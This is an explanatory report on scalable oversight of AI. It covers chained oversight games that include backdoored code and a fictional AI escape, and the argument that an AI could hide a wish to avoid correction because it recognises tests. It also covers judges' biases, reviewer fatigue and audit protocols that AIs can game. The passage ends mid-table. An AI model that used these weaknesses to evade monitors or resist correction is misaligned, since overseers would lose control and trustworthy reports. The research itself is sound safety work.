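This is the Bradley-Terry curve on a different scale. An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. An AI's rating in a particular game can differ from its general ability, so the researchers measured separately how skill at overseeing and skill at evading oversight rose with general ability. They used Chatbot Arena ratings as the measure of general ability.

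They had language models play Debate, with the judge as overseer, and three other games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for malicious behaviour hidden in a program. In Wargames, the overseer tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping from a company.

In a chain, a trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger AI becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The whole chain works only if every step succeeds, so the researchers multiply the steps' probabilities of success.

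More steps mean a smaller gap between each overseer and the AI it judges, but also more chances to fail. Suppose ratings in a game rise point for point with general ability, and an overseer has an 800-point advantage over an equally able opponent. The chain has to extend from the first overseer to an AI whose general rating is 800 points higher.

| Number of steps | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning all of them |
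|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 91% | 83% |
| 5 | 98% | 88% |
| 10 | 98% | 85% |
| 20 | 99% | 78% |

If overseers had no advantage over equally capable opponents, a single step would be best, because even a tiny step would fail about half the time.

Engels and colleagues used the skill levels they had measured and the best number of steps to estimate the chance of success when the final AI's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's. It was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate's rate is only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The rates fall further as the gap widens.

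The games also differed in which side gained more from greater ability. In Debate, stronger models were better judges but no better at misleading judges. In Backdoor Code, attackers improved faster than overseers, mainly because they more often wrote backdoors that worked. These are simple games in which the researchers told the models to be deceptive, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to real oversight.

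The calculation counts each step as either a complete success or a complete failure. An overseer that leaves the next AI with a slight bias must be counted as one or the other, although its effect on later steps might be very different from either. The calculation also assumes that later steps can't undo a failure. If each step fails with probability b, the earlier formula with a = 1 − b gives the chance that at least one step has failed, and this chance climbs towards 100% as steps are added. Even if each step succeeds 99% of the time, a chain of 69 steps is more likely than not to fail. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that in reality the steps may depend on each other in ways that make errors grow or shrink.

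### Would a nearly right AI help to fix itself?

Christiano has argued that errors could shrink because the AIs themselves would help to correct them. He calls an AI corrigible if it helps people to notice its mistakes, fix them and stay in control. Even if such an AI is slightly wrong about what its overseers want, it can still tell that they would prefer it to understand them better, so it helps them to improve it and to build successors that are closer to what they want. Christiano describes this as a basin of attraction, because an AI that starts close enough to the right behaviour moves closer to it. In the formula, a would be below 1.

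An AI may not need to understand people well to get into the basin. It can predict that someone doesn't want to be lied to, or wants it to switch off when they press the off switch, without an accurate picture of their values. Christiano contrasts such an AI with one that cooperates only because it believes its long-term goals match the person's. If those goals differ even slightly, the second AI has a reason to resist correction.

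The basin also explains why Christiano models failure as all-or-nothing. If AIs correct small errors by themselves, the main danger is a sudden failure that knocks one out of the basin, and reliability amplification makes such a failure less likely. If they don't correct small errors, his model leaves out an important part of the problem.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a 2025 essay, argues that this process will fix the visible problems and then stall. It compares AI developers to engineers who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake, but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests soon reveal leaks and poor balance. To prepare for the storm, the engineers need to understand how the ocean differs from the lake, which they can't learn from more lake tests.

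Goals that had no effect in an AI's early tests could start to matter after it has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims. The AI may want to warn its developers, but it too would have to guess how it will change. Developers often try to remove bad behaviour by training against examples of it, but this may only teach the AI to pass the test, which would remove the evidence of the problem without fixing it.

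The essay argues that even if developers made each change slowly and kept testing throughout, an AI that no longer wanted correction could hide this, because an AI capable of doing research would probably know when it was being tested. It accepts that every problem fixed improves the odds, but concludes that building advanced AI this way is nearly certain to fail. It bases that estimate on imagining flaws that would pass every test, and acknowledges that doing so could exaggerate the risk.

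Both sides could be right about different errors. Suppose an AI starts with visible errors on 9% of questions and hidden errors on 1%. Each round of correction halves the visible errors, while the hidden ones grow by half. The total falls from 10% to 4.5% after two rounds, which looks like a basin of attraction. By the sixth round, the total has risen to about 11.5%, and nearly all the remaining errors are hidden.

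*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, 2026) found that an AI can drift in this way even when its training data look harmless. Abdel Sadek repeatedly trained a model on its own safe answers, and each new model became the teacher for the next. The teacher also received an extra cue that was harmless in itself. The original model refused harmful requests, but its successors became steadily more willing to comply with a wide range of them. Abdel Sadek also found harmless prompts that led to the same result. A reviewer who checked only whether the training answers were safe would have had little reason to object.

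*RSI Arena* (2026) had ten leading AI models each train a chatbot from the same starting model. Each AI then saw how people had voted on its chatbot's answers and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten chatbots became more popular, even after an adjustment for style, but their gains on standard tests of ability were modest and had no clear link to their popularity. Some of the AIs had encouraged longer answers. Using a separate safety test, the researchers found that one chatbot had become more willing to help with harmful requests.

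## How far do biased judges go wrong in experiments?

In experiments on hard questions, people who judge an AI's answers typically misjudge between a quarter and a half of them. Judges also tend to err on the same questions, often the ones the AI itself gets wrong, so adding more judges may not help much.

### When judges know the AI's answer

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it too much weight. People who know that an AI is usually right have a reason to believe its answer before they check it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects oversight. They started from an encouraging result by Bowman and colleagues (2022), who found that people who discussed difficult questions with a language model did better than either people or the model alone.

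Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those conversations and found that, on factual questions, people who sent the model more messages were less likely to be right. They sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If people had succeeded by cross-examining the model, they would probably have sent more messages before correct answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. The evidence is indirect, because harder questions also lead to longer conversations, and the pattern did not appear in a reading task.

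Suppose a model is right on 75% of two-choice questions. A person can answer 40% of the questions with 95% accuracy, and copies the model on the rest. Together they score 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 75% = 83%, even though the person never finds a flaw in the model's reasoning. Their advantage over the model alone disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

For their experiments, Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects that few people know: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four two-choice questions with GPT-3.5. The model's direct answer was right on three of the four, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers.

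Participants scored 55% before the conversation and 71% after it. They would have scored 75% by always copying the model's direct answer. Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall, and neither did telling people about a possible £6 bonus.

Each participant had one question that the model got wrong, and only 72 of the 192 (38%) answered it correctly, which is worse than chance. On the other questions they scored about 82%. Of those 72, 40 caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies, and the model gave another 20 the right answer during the conversation. Looking for contradictions would not work against an AI whose false account is consistent. People who had read both arguments did better on the questions that the model got wrong, which is a good sign for debate, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

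The second experiment gave people more time and access to the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and its reasoning, then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of things to check, written by the same model. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the list's suggestions were likely to help.

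Doing research made the participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for any of the AI's claims made people surer of its conclusion. For instance, a search might confirm that the AI had translated one Lojban word correctly, which doesn't show that it chose the right sentence.

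AI judges can behave similarly. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files before ruling on another AI's work. For both proprietary models in the study, a biasing cue changed more verdicts when the judge investigated more.

Ten other people researched the freelancers' questions without seeing an AI's answer and also averaged 73%. But their scores varied much more. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points, against 4 for people who saw the answer without the list. Two of the ten beat all 106 freelancers, with 90% and 88%, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to prove much, but seeing the same AI answer may make judges' answers more alike. If so, a majority vote would correct fewer of their errors.

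In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple methods and that their results are weak evidence about how promising scalable oversight is in general.

### Debate with judges who hold strong beliefs

Most experiments on debate compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), AIs debated questions about a text that the judge could not read. Human judges were right up to 88% of the time. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but a stronger single adviser made them less accurate because judges agreed with it more often.

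The hidden text stood in for an AI's greater knowledge. Kenton and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), used AI judges and a wider range of tasks. When the debaters had no hidden text, judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered directly. In another test, the AI chose which answer to defend. Adding an opponent made the judge more accurate when the AI had chosen the wrong answer, but less accurate when the AI had chosen the right one.

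Neither study tested judges who already had strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. Participants judged specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They gave an answer, questioned either two AI debaters or a single adviser over three rounds, and answered again. Each session took about 11 minutes. The table shows how often they were right.

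| Judges | Debate, before and after | Single adviser, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |

After debate, judges with mainstream beliefs scored 15.2 points higher than those who consulted a single adviser. About half of that gap came from the adviser making judges less accurate. Among sceptics the gap was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. In the published version of the study, which adds claims about climate change, debate's overall advantage was 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

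Debate reduced the judges' error rate from 37% to 30%. The two groups' error rates were about two percentage points apart both before and after debate, so people's general views on the pandemic seem to have had little effect on how accurately they judged these claims.

Confidence in a particular answer mattered more. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, those less than 40% confident in it switched to the right one in 62% of debates, while those at least 70% confident switched in only 33%.

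Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the single adviser argued for a wrong one.

### Judges who start with a false belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten little-known scientific and technological topics. About half of their 507 participants started with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably misjudge claims about how the United States regulated them in the 1970s. In the basic test, each person gave an answer, read one debate and answered again.

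Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41%, which is worse than chance, to 58%, while a single adviser raised it only to about 50%. The improvement from debate is substantial, but the judges were still wrong 42% of the time. They were right more often, 75% of the time, when they reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but only 28% of judgments met that standard.

Combining several people's verdicts helped too. The accuracy of majority votes rose from 43% before debate to 63% after it, and that of votes weighted by confidence rose from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

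### AI judges in place of people

Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges personas that matched their human participants' backgrounds and beliefs. When the debaters knew the persona, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for the same AI without a persona. But the personas did not make the AI a good imitation of the people. After a debate, a judge with a persona agreed with the corresponding person on only 66% of claims, compared with 68% for a judge without one. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues depends on a model that imitates human judges, so disagreement on a third of questions would be far too much.

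Carro and colleagues got less encouraging results when they instructed AI judges to hold a true or false belief about a topic. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 13% of questions correctly before debate and 8% after it. With a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93%. Debate mostly reinforced what the judge already believed. Results for other models varied. With a false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 17% to 6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. An instruction to believe something may not work like a real belief, so these results are better evidence about AI judges than about people.

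The researchers also put AI judges in panels of seven to discuss their verdicts. When every judge was a copy of the same model, discussion did not improve accuracy. Judges in the minority gave up a right answer 17% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 9% of the time. With different models and personas on the panel, those rates were 11% and 28%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. This fits the argument that copies of one model make poor independent reviewers.

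### Advisers who try to agree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make judging easier by having two AI advisers cooperate. The advisers start with different answers. In each of up to five rounds, they look for the crux, the specific point that divides them, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge then reads the exchange and chooses an answer.

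Weak AI judges answered 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one adviser had started with the right answer. They were right 62.1% of the time with cooperation, 57.0% after reading arguments that the advisers had written separately, and 49.2% with debate. Always following the more accurate adviser would have scored 64.6%, although a judge might not know which one that was. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than cooperation.

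The paper's theory gives the judge two small error rates. If we treat q as the same for every question, the judge's accuracy is roughly

(1 − ε_agr) × P(advisers agree on the right answer) + (1 − ε_dis) × q × P(advisers still disagree)

Here ε_agr is the chance that the judge rejects an answer both advisers accept, and ε_dis is the chance that the judge picks neither of two competing answers. Both rates measure how often the judge departs from the advisers, whether or not the advisers are right. Only q measures the judge's skill. It is the chance that the judge picks the right answer when the advisers still disagree.

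Suppose the advisers agree on the right answer 60% of the time, agree on a wrong one 36% of the time and disagree the other 4%. A judge who accepts every agreed answer and otherwise tosses a coin is right 62% of the time. A judge who instead resolves every disagreement correctly is right 64% of the time, only two points more.

The experiment came close to this. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one AI judge accepted 605 of the 607 agreed answers. A judge with ε_agr near zero accepts almost every mistake that the advisers share. The result therefore depends mainly on the advisers, whom Jiang and colleagues assume to be honest. Their choice of questions also left out cases where both advisers start with the same wrong answer.

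### Can rhetoric make a wrong answer win?

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AIs debate who was guilty in four detective stories. One AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most versions, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a human bias, for example by making them longer, adding jargon or including logical fallacies. The 369 participants each judged one debate and earned a bonus if they named the real culprit.

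The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong. No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical attempt at manipulation might have less effect. Only 30% of participants who read a manipulated debate could tell which side was using the technique. Those who could tell chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for those who could not.

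Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the same side always spoke first in a given story, so differences between the four stories may explain some of the gap. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) instead found an advantage for the second speaker. As with ratings, randomising the order deals with either bias.

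The 2025 paper also let AIs choose which side of a subjective question to defend. They tended to choose the side that matched the judge's persona rather than their own prior beliefs. They were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which would favour the truth only where their beliefs are accurate.

### Are these errors small enough for the theorems?

Error rates like these are much too high for Irving's protocol. If ε is 30%, a true claim is sure to win only if its support holds up when 60% of the questions are answered wrongly, and no majority vote can withstand that many errors.

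The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because the researchers deliberately chose hard questions and their judges had to weigh a whole dispute instead of one narrow point at the end. People may be much more reliable on narrow points, unless the AIs steer the debate towards ones that people get wrong, but none of these experiments tested that.

The effect of rhetoric, an average shift of 8.6 percentage points, is easier to compare with the theorem on doubly-efficient debate. The theorem allows a bias of ten points if K, the sensitivity of the procedure, is 1, but only five if K is 2, so a shift of 8.6 points is acceptable only for very insensitive procedures. Even then, the limit applies to the largest bias on any question, which could be well above the average.

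The errors also cluster on particular questions. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues estimated that the probability people gave to the right answer varied much more between questions than between people, with standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 on the log-odds scale. If the typical probability is 77%, a question one standard deviation harder lowers it to 59%, while a judge one standard deviation weaker lowers it only to 71%. One would expect this if judges share many of their errors.

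The clusters did not clearly follow subjects. The analysis found little difference between law, surgery and Lojban, though these are too few subjects to be sure. In the first experiment, the AI's mistakes predicted people's errors much better. People erred on 18% of the questions the AI got right and 62% of those it got wrong. Developers could not use this to identify the dangerous questions in advance, because they would need to know which questions the AI got wrong.

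Even a full record of judges' accuracy can be hard to interpret. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out that when accuracy falls on harder questions, judges may be guessing more, or false arguments may be winning more often. Only the latter rewards AIs for dishonesty. To help tell the two apart, they assembled solutions in which experts had marked or described the errors, so that others can check whether a judge rejects an argument for the right reason.

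Most of these experiments used short tasks and paid participants. People spent about seven minutes on each question in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, and at least one freelancer in the second passed the work to someone else. Trained staff who know the subject might do better, although long shifts and routine could make their judgments worse.

A more serious limit is that researchers in these recent studies told the debaters how to argue but did not train them to win over the judge. Ordinary RLHF has made AIs better at misleading raters, so training could make debaters more manipulative, though it could also make them better at exposing manipulation. Carro and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which training debaters with a weak AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another study from that year, training by debate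 led to less exploitation of flawed rewards than standard training on AI feedback.

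## What do fatigue and routine do to people who review an AI at work?

The participants in most of those experiments worked for minutes or hours and had reason to expect wrong answers. People who review an AI as their job may go days without finding a serious problem, and they have to be as careful with the thousandth output as with the first. Radiologists and airport screeners do similar work, and research on them suggests that reviewers will miss more problems than a short test predicts.

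Fatigue and routine matter for control protocols, which usually treat people as trustworthy but scarce. Under that assumption, the protocols represent human failure as the share of harmful acts that reviewers miss.

### Ability and readiness to object

Reviewers can miss a problem because they can't tell it from acceptable work, or because they need a lot of evidence before they object. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that every output seems suspicious to the reviewer to some degree, that bad outputs seem more suspicious on average, and that the reviewer objects when suspicion exceeds some cut-off.

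Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average bad output and the average good one, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the cut-off lies above the midpoint between them. Both follow from the hit rate H, the share of bad outputs the reviewer objects to, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of good ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. A reviewer who catches 90% of bad outputs and wrongly objects to 10% of good ones has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. The table shows what happens if this reviewer becomes more reluctant to object but stays just as good at telling bad outputs from good ones.

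| Criterion c | Bad outputs missed | Good outputs wrongly flagged | Error fraction if 1 output in 1,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 39% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 76% | 0.05% | 0.13% |

The error fraction falls from 10% to about 0.1%, even though the reviewer goes from missing a tenth of the problems to missing three quarters. An employer who tracked only the error fraction would think the reviewer was improving.

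Reluctance to flag outputs can even be sensible. When one output in 1,000 is bad, this reviewer would make the fewest mistakes by setting c at ln(999)/2.56, or about 2.7, and would then miss 92% of the bad outputs. But if a miss does as much harm as 999 false alarms, the best value of c is 0.

### When problems are rare

People become more reluctant to say they have found something when there is little to find. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and reduced the share of images that contained one from 50% to 1%. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

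Targets are rarer still in some real jobs. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* estimates that breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Those are the worst figures, not averages, and rarity may not fully explain them, since real tumours and weapons can be hard to see.

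In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which 1–30% of images contained a target with searches in which 40–60% did. When targets were rare, people's criterion was higher by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). This is a very large effect, but it isn't a change of 1.8 in c, because the standard deviation here measures how much people differ from each other. Sensitivity, which is how well people can tell targets from other things, changed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

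The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, which can be a sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. But the shift could be larger when people review an AI, because it grew as the gap in prevalence widened. Most of the low-prevalence searches had targets in 2–5% of images, and serious problems in an AI's work could be much rarer. The analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices, so hiring experts may not solve the problem.

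People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people searching for such targets looked at fewer objects in each image and decided more quickly that nothing was there. A reviewer of AI-written code might similarly open fewer files. The reviewer would then miss any flaw in the unopened files, and a lower criterion for reporting flaws would not help alone.

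### Feedback and planted problems

In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, people's criterion for reporting a signal rose by almost one standard deviation more in studies that told them after each decision whether they were right than in studies that gave no feedback. People probably learn to expect nothing, because nearly every message confirms that there was nothing to find.

Levari and colleagues found that, without feedback, people sometimes began to include milder cases in a category when it became rare. Someone who reviews AI output may never learn which approvals were mistakes, so experiments with constant feedback could overstate how reluctant that person will become to object. The reviewer might instead start objecting to harmless work, which would waste that work but be less dangerous than approving harmful work.

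Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of searches in which targets were common and people got feedback, with no feedback the rest of the time. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as one would expect if their criterion had changed but their sensitivity had not.

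An AI company could do something similar by planting known problems among the outputs that people review, but the evidence from medicine is not encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials (extra cases known to contain a target) did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and notes that it also occurs in trained radiologists and airport officers. Planted problems also have to resemble real ones, and nobody knows what the most important failures of a future AI will look like.

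### Attention over a shift

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, ran the classic experiment on sustained attention in the 1940s to find out why radar operators missed submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and reported its rare jumps of twice the usual length. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. After that, they got only slightly worse.

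If three independent reviewers each miss 16% of problems, about 0.4% of problems get past all three. If each reviewer's miss rate rises to 26% after half an hour, about 1.8% get past all three, more than four times as many.

Results from a real workplace are more reassuring. In England, two people read every breast-screening image, usually in batches. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial covering about 1.2 million women at 46 centres. In half the batches, the second reader read the images in a different order from the first, so that the two readers would not be most tired when reading the same women's images. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with this change and 0.87% without it.

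Either the mammogram readers' attention didn't decline much over a batch, or the decline didn't affect which cancers they found. They were trained specialists who could set their own pace and take breaks, whereas Mackworth's volunteers had to catch a signal that vanished at once. Reviewing an AI's work is more like reading mammograms in that the output stays on the screen. But the trial compared two orders of reading and doesn't show how many cancers both readers missed.

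### Advice that people stop checking

People who review an AI often have help from another automated system, such as a filter that scores each output. Good advice saves effort, but it also gives people a reason to look less closely. Recchia and colleagues saw a related problem, confirmation bias, in people who knew an AI's answer before they began their research.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

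| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, so a test with mostly good suggestions would not have shown who could work without them. The experts resisted bad advice much better than the others, but it still misled them more than half the time.

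People can become less careful reviewers when an AI gives better advice. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess job applications with the help of an AI, and varied how good the AI was. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and judged less accurately than those with the worse one. People overseeing an AI that is nearly always right may therefore relax while its remaining errors still matter.

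Language models have a similar effect. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave management consultants a business problem on which GPT-4 tended to reach a plausible but wrong conclusion. Consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those who worked alone. These consultants were using the AI to do a task, so a reviewer whose only job is to find its faults might be more sceptical.

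### Three reviewers in a row

Organisations often deal with human error by adding another layer of review. Suppose three reviewers each catch 90% of problems, independently of one another. All three miss a problem in 0.1³ = 0.1% of cases. If each catches only 70%, all three miss it in 0.3³ = 2.7% of cases, so tripling each reviewer's miss rate makes the group's miss rate 27 times as high.

Tired reviewers may miss more than a miss rate measured with fresh reviewers would predict, and this underestimate compounds when a calculation combines several layers of review.

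The figure of 2.7% also assumes that the reviewers' lapses are unconnected. Suppose instead that all three are fresh for half of the cases and miss 10% of problems, and that all three are tired for the other half and miss 50%. Each still misses 30% on average, but together they miss

½ × 0.1³ + ½ × 0.5³ = 6.3%

This is more than twice the figure for independent reviewers, although no individual's record is any worse. Staff who share the same hours, training and deadlines could easily show such a pattern. If they worked different shifts, they would no longer tend to tire at the same time, but they would keep any habit they all share, such as skipping long log files.

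Layers of review can also weaken each other. If 1% of an AI's outputs are bad and each reviewer catches 90% of the bad ones, about 0.1% of the outputs that reach the second reviewer are bad, and about 0.01% of those that reach the third. Each layer makes problems rarer for the next, and people miss a larger share of problems when they are rare. A second reviewer who knows that someone has already approved an output has another reason to expect nothing wrong. Showing reviewers the same outputs in parallel, without telling them the others' verdicts, would avoid both effects but require more reading.

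### A penalty that allows for reviewers' errors

Two papers from May 2026 build imperfect reviewers into a formal argument. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* assumes that there is always a safe fallback action, such as doing nothing. Several overseers score every action the AI proposes, and the system picks the action with the highest value of

U − λΔ

U is the AI's estimate of how useful the action is. Δ is the penalty described earlier, based on how far the overseers' scores for the action differ from their scores for the fallback, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

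As we saw, score errors that total σ move this penalty by at most 2σ. The paper also calculates how cautious the system has to be to make up for them. Suppose every harmful action deserves a penalty of at least κ, and no action looks better than the fallback by more than B. The system is certain to avoid harm if

λ ≥ B / (κ − 2σ)

With B = 1 and κ = 10, the required λ is 0.1 for perfect overseers, 0.17 when σ is 2, and 0.5 when σ is 4. At σ = 5, no value of λ is guaranteed to work. Below that, developers can compensate for worse reviewers with more caution, which blocks more useful actions.

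Nobody knows σ in advance, and it may grow as reviewers tire, so the system adjusts λ as it goes. After each action it adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where ℓ is the harm done on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the developers will accept and η is the size of the steps. If α is 5%, one fully harmful action raises λ by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. After t + 1 actions, the average harm is at most

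α + (a constant)/(t + 1)

The guarantee holds whatever situations come up, as long as a large enough λ would always make the system choose the fallback. It covers overseers who review less well as the day goes on, because the system becomes more cautious once the harm appears.

But someone has to notice the harm. Late reports matter little in the long run, since a delay of up to D steps adds only D/(t + 1) to the bound. Random errors also average out as reports accumulate, but consistent errors in one direction can permanently shift the result by as much as their own size. If people overlook 30% of harmful actions, a system that holds the harm they notice at 5% can settle at a true rate of 5%/0.7, or about 7%. If they overlook 90%, the true rate can reach 50%.

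The researchers tested the method on 300 software problems. In about half, they told a strong AI to include a security flaw in its most thorough solution. They called a weaker AI ten times to score each solution, showing it only that solution and four other files from the project.

| Rule for choosing a solution | Flawed solutions accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the quickest attempt | 0% | 12.0% |
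| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough attempt | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets, but at a 5% target it gave up most of the benefit of the thorough solutions. In another test, the researchers suddenly raised the share of problems with a planted flaw from 20% to 80%. During that period, the system with a 5% target accepted flawed solutions 6.1% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold.

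In these tests the system learned at once whether it had accepted a flaw, but human reviewers often don't find out right away. The paper also acknowledges that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because λ rises only after the catastrophe has happened.

### Why a good record discourages checking

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, treat review as a problem of incentives, as economists do with policing and tax inspection. One AI, the solver, gives answers. An auditor decides whether to check them, earning a reward for catching a bad answer and paying a cost for each check and for each false alarm. In their simplest model, checking is worthwhile only while the share of good answers is below

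(reward for a catch − cost of a check) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

If a catch earns 10 points and the two deductions are 1 point each, the auditor should stop checking once more than 82% of answers are good. The solver then has less reason to behave well. A larger reward for catches raises the threshold but doesn't remove the conflict.

The auditor in the experiment was also an AI. It either tried to write a test that would expose a fault in the solver's program or declined to object. Under one fixed set of rewards, the solver improved, and partway through training the auditor was declining to object 99.7% of the time. Faulty programs then went unchallenged. When Agarwal and colleagues kept adjusting the rewards during training, faulty programs fell from 62% to 29% of all the solver's responses, partly because the solver learned to decline tasks it would probably have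 failed. They ran each version only once.

People have motives other than points, so this isn't direct evidence about them. But a manager who judges reviewers by the problems they catch and complains about delays creates much the same incentives.

### Adding random checks

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a form of review that continues even if the auditor goes quiet:

1. The solver submits an answer.
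2. The auditor, a cheap first screen, flags it or lets it pass.
3. A judge, who may be a person and may make mistakes, reviews every flagged answer and a random share ρ of the rest.

The random choice comes after the answer and the flag are final, and neither AI can see it. So every answer has at least probability ρ of reaching the judge. If the judge finds a bad answer that the auditor let pass, both AIs can lose points, so the auditor can't do well just by staying silent.

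Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are bad. The auditor flags 60 of these and 495 good ones, and the judge reviews all the flagged answers plus 5% of the rest. That 5% is about 472 answers, of which about two are bad. Since each of the two stands for 20, a perfect judge would estimate 60 + 2 × 20 = 100 bad answers. A judge who misses 30% of bad answers would estimate about 70, because the method relies on the judge's verdicts even when they are wrong. With so few bad answers in the 5% sample, the estimate would also vary a lot by chance.

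Like a baggage screener, a judge reading the random sample is looking for something that rarely appears. About 11% of the flagged answers are bad, but only 0.4% of the unflagged ones. If the judge reads the two groups separately, the research on rare targets suggests that they will miss a larger share of the bad answers in the unflagged group. Mixing the groups and hiding the flags would give the judge a single set in which 6% of the answers are bad.

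Random review deters bad answers only if the penalty is large enough. In a simplified version of the formula, the penalty has to exceed what the solver gains from a bad answer, divided by

q_bad × h − q_good × f

where q_bad and q_good are the chances that bad and good answers reach the judge, and h and f are the judge's hit and false-alarm rates. With the numbers above, q_bad is 62% and q_good is just under 10%. The table gives the smallest penalty that works, as a multiple of the gain.

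| Judge | Auditor works as above | Auditor never flags anything |
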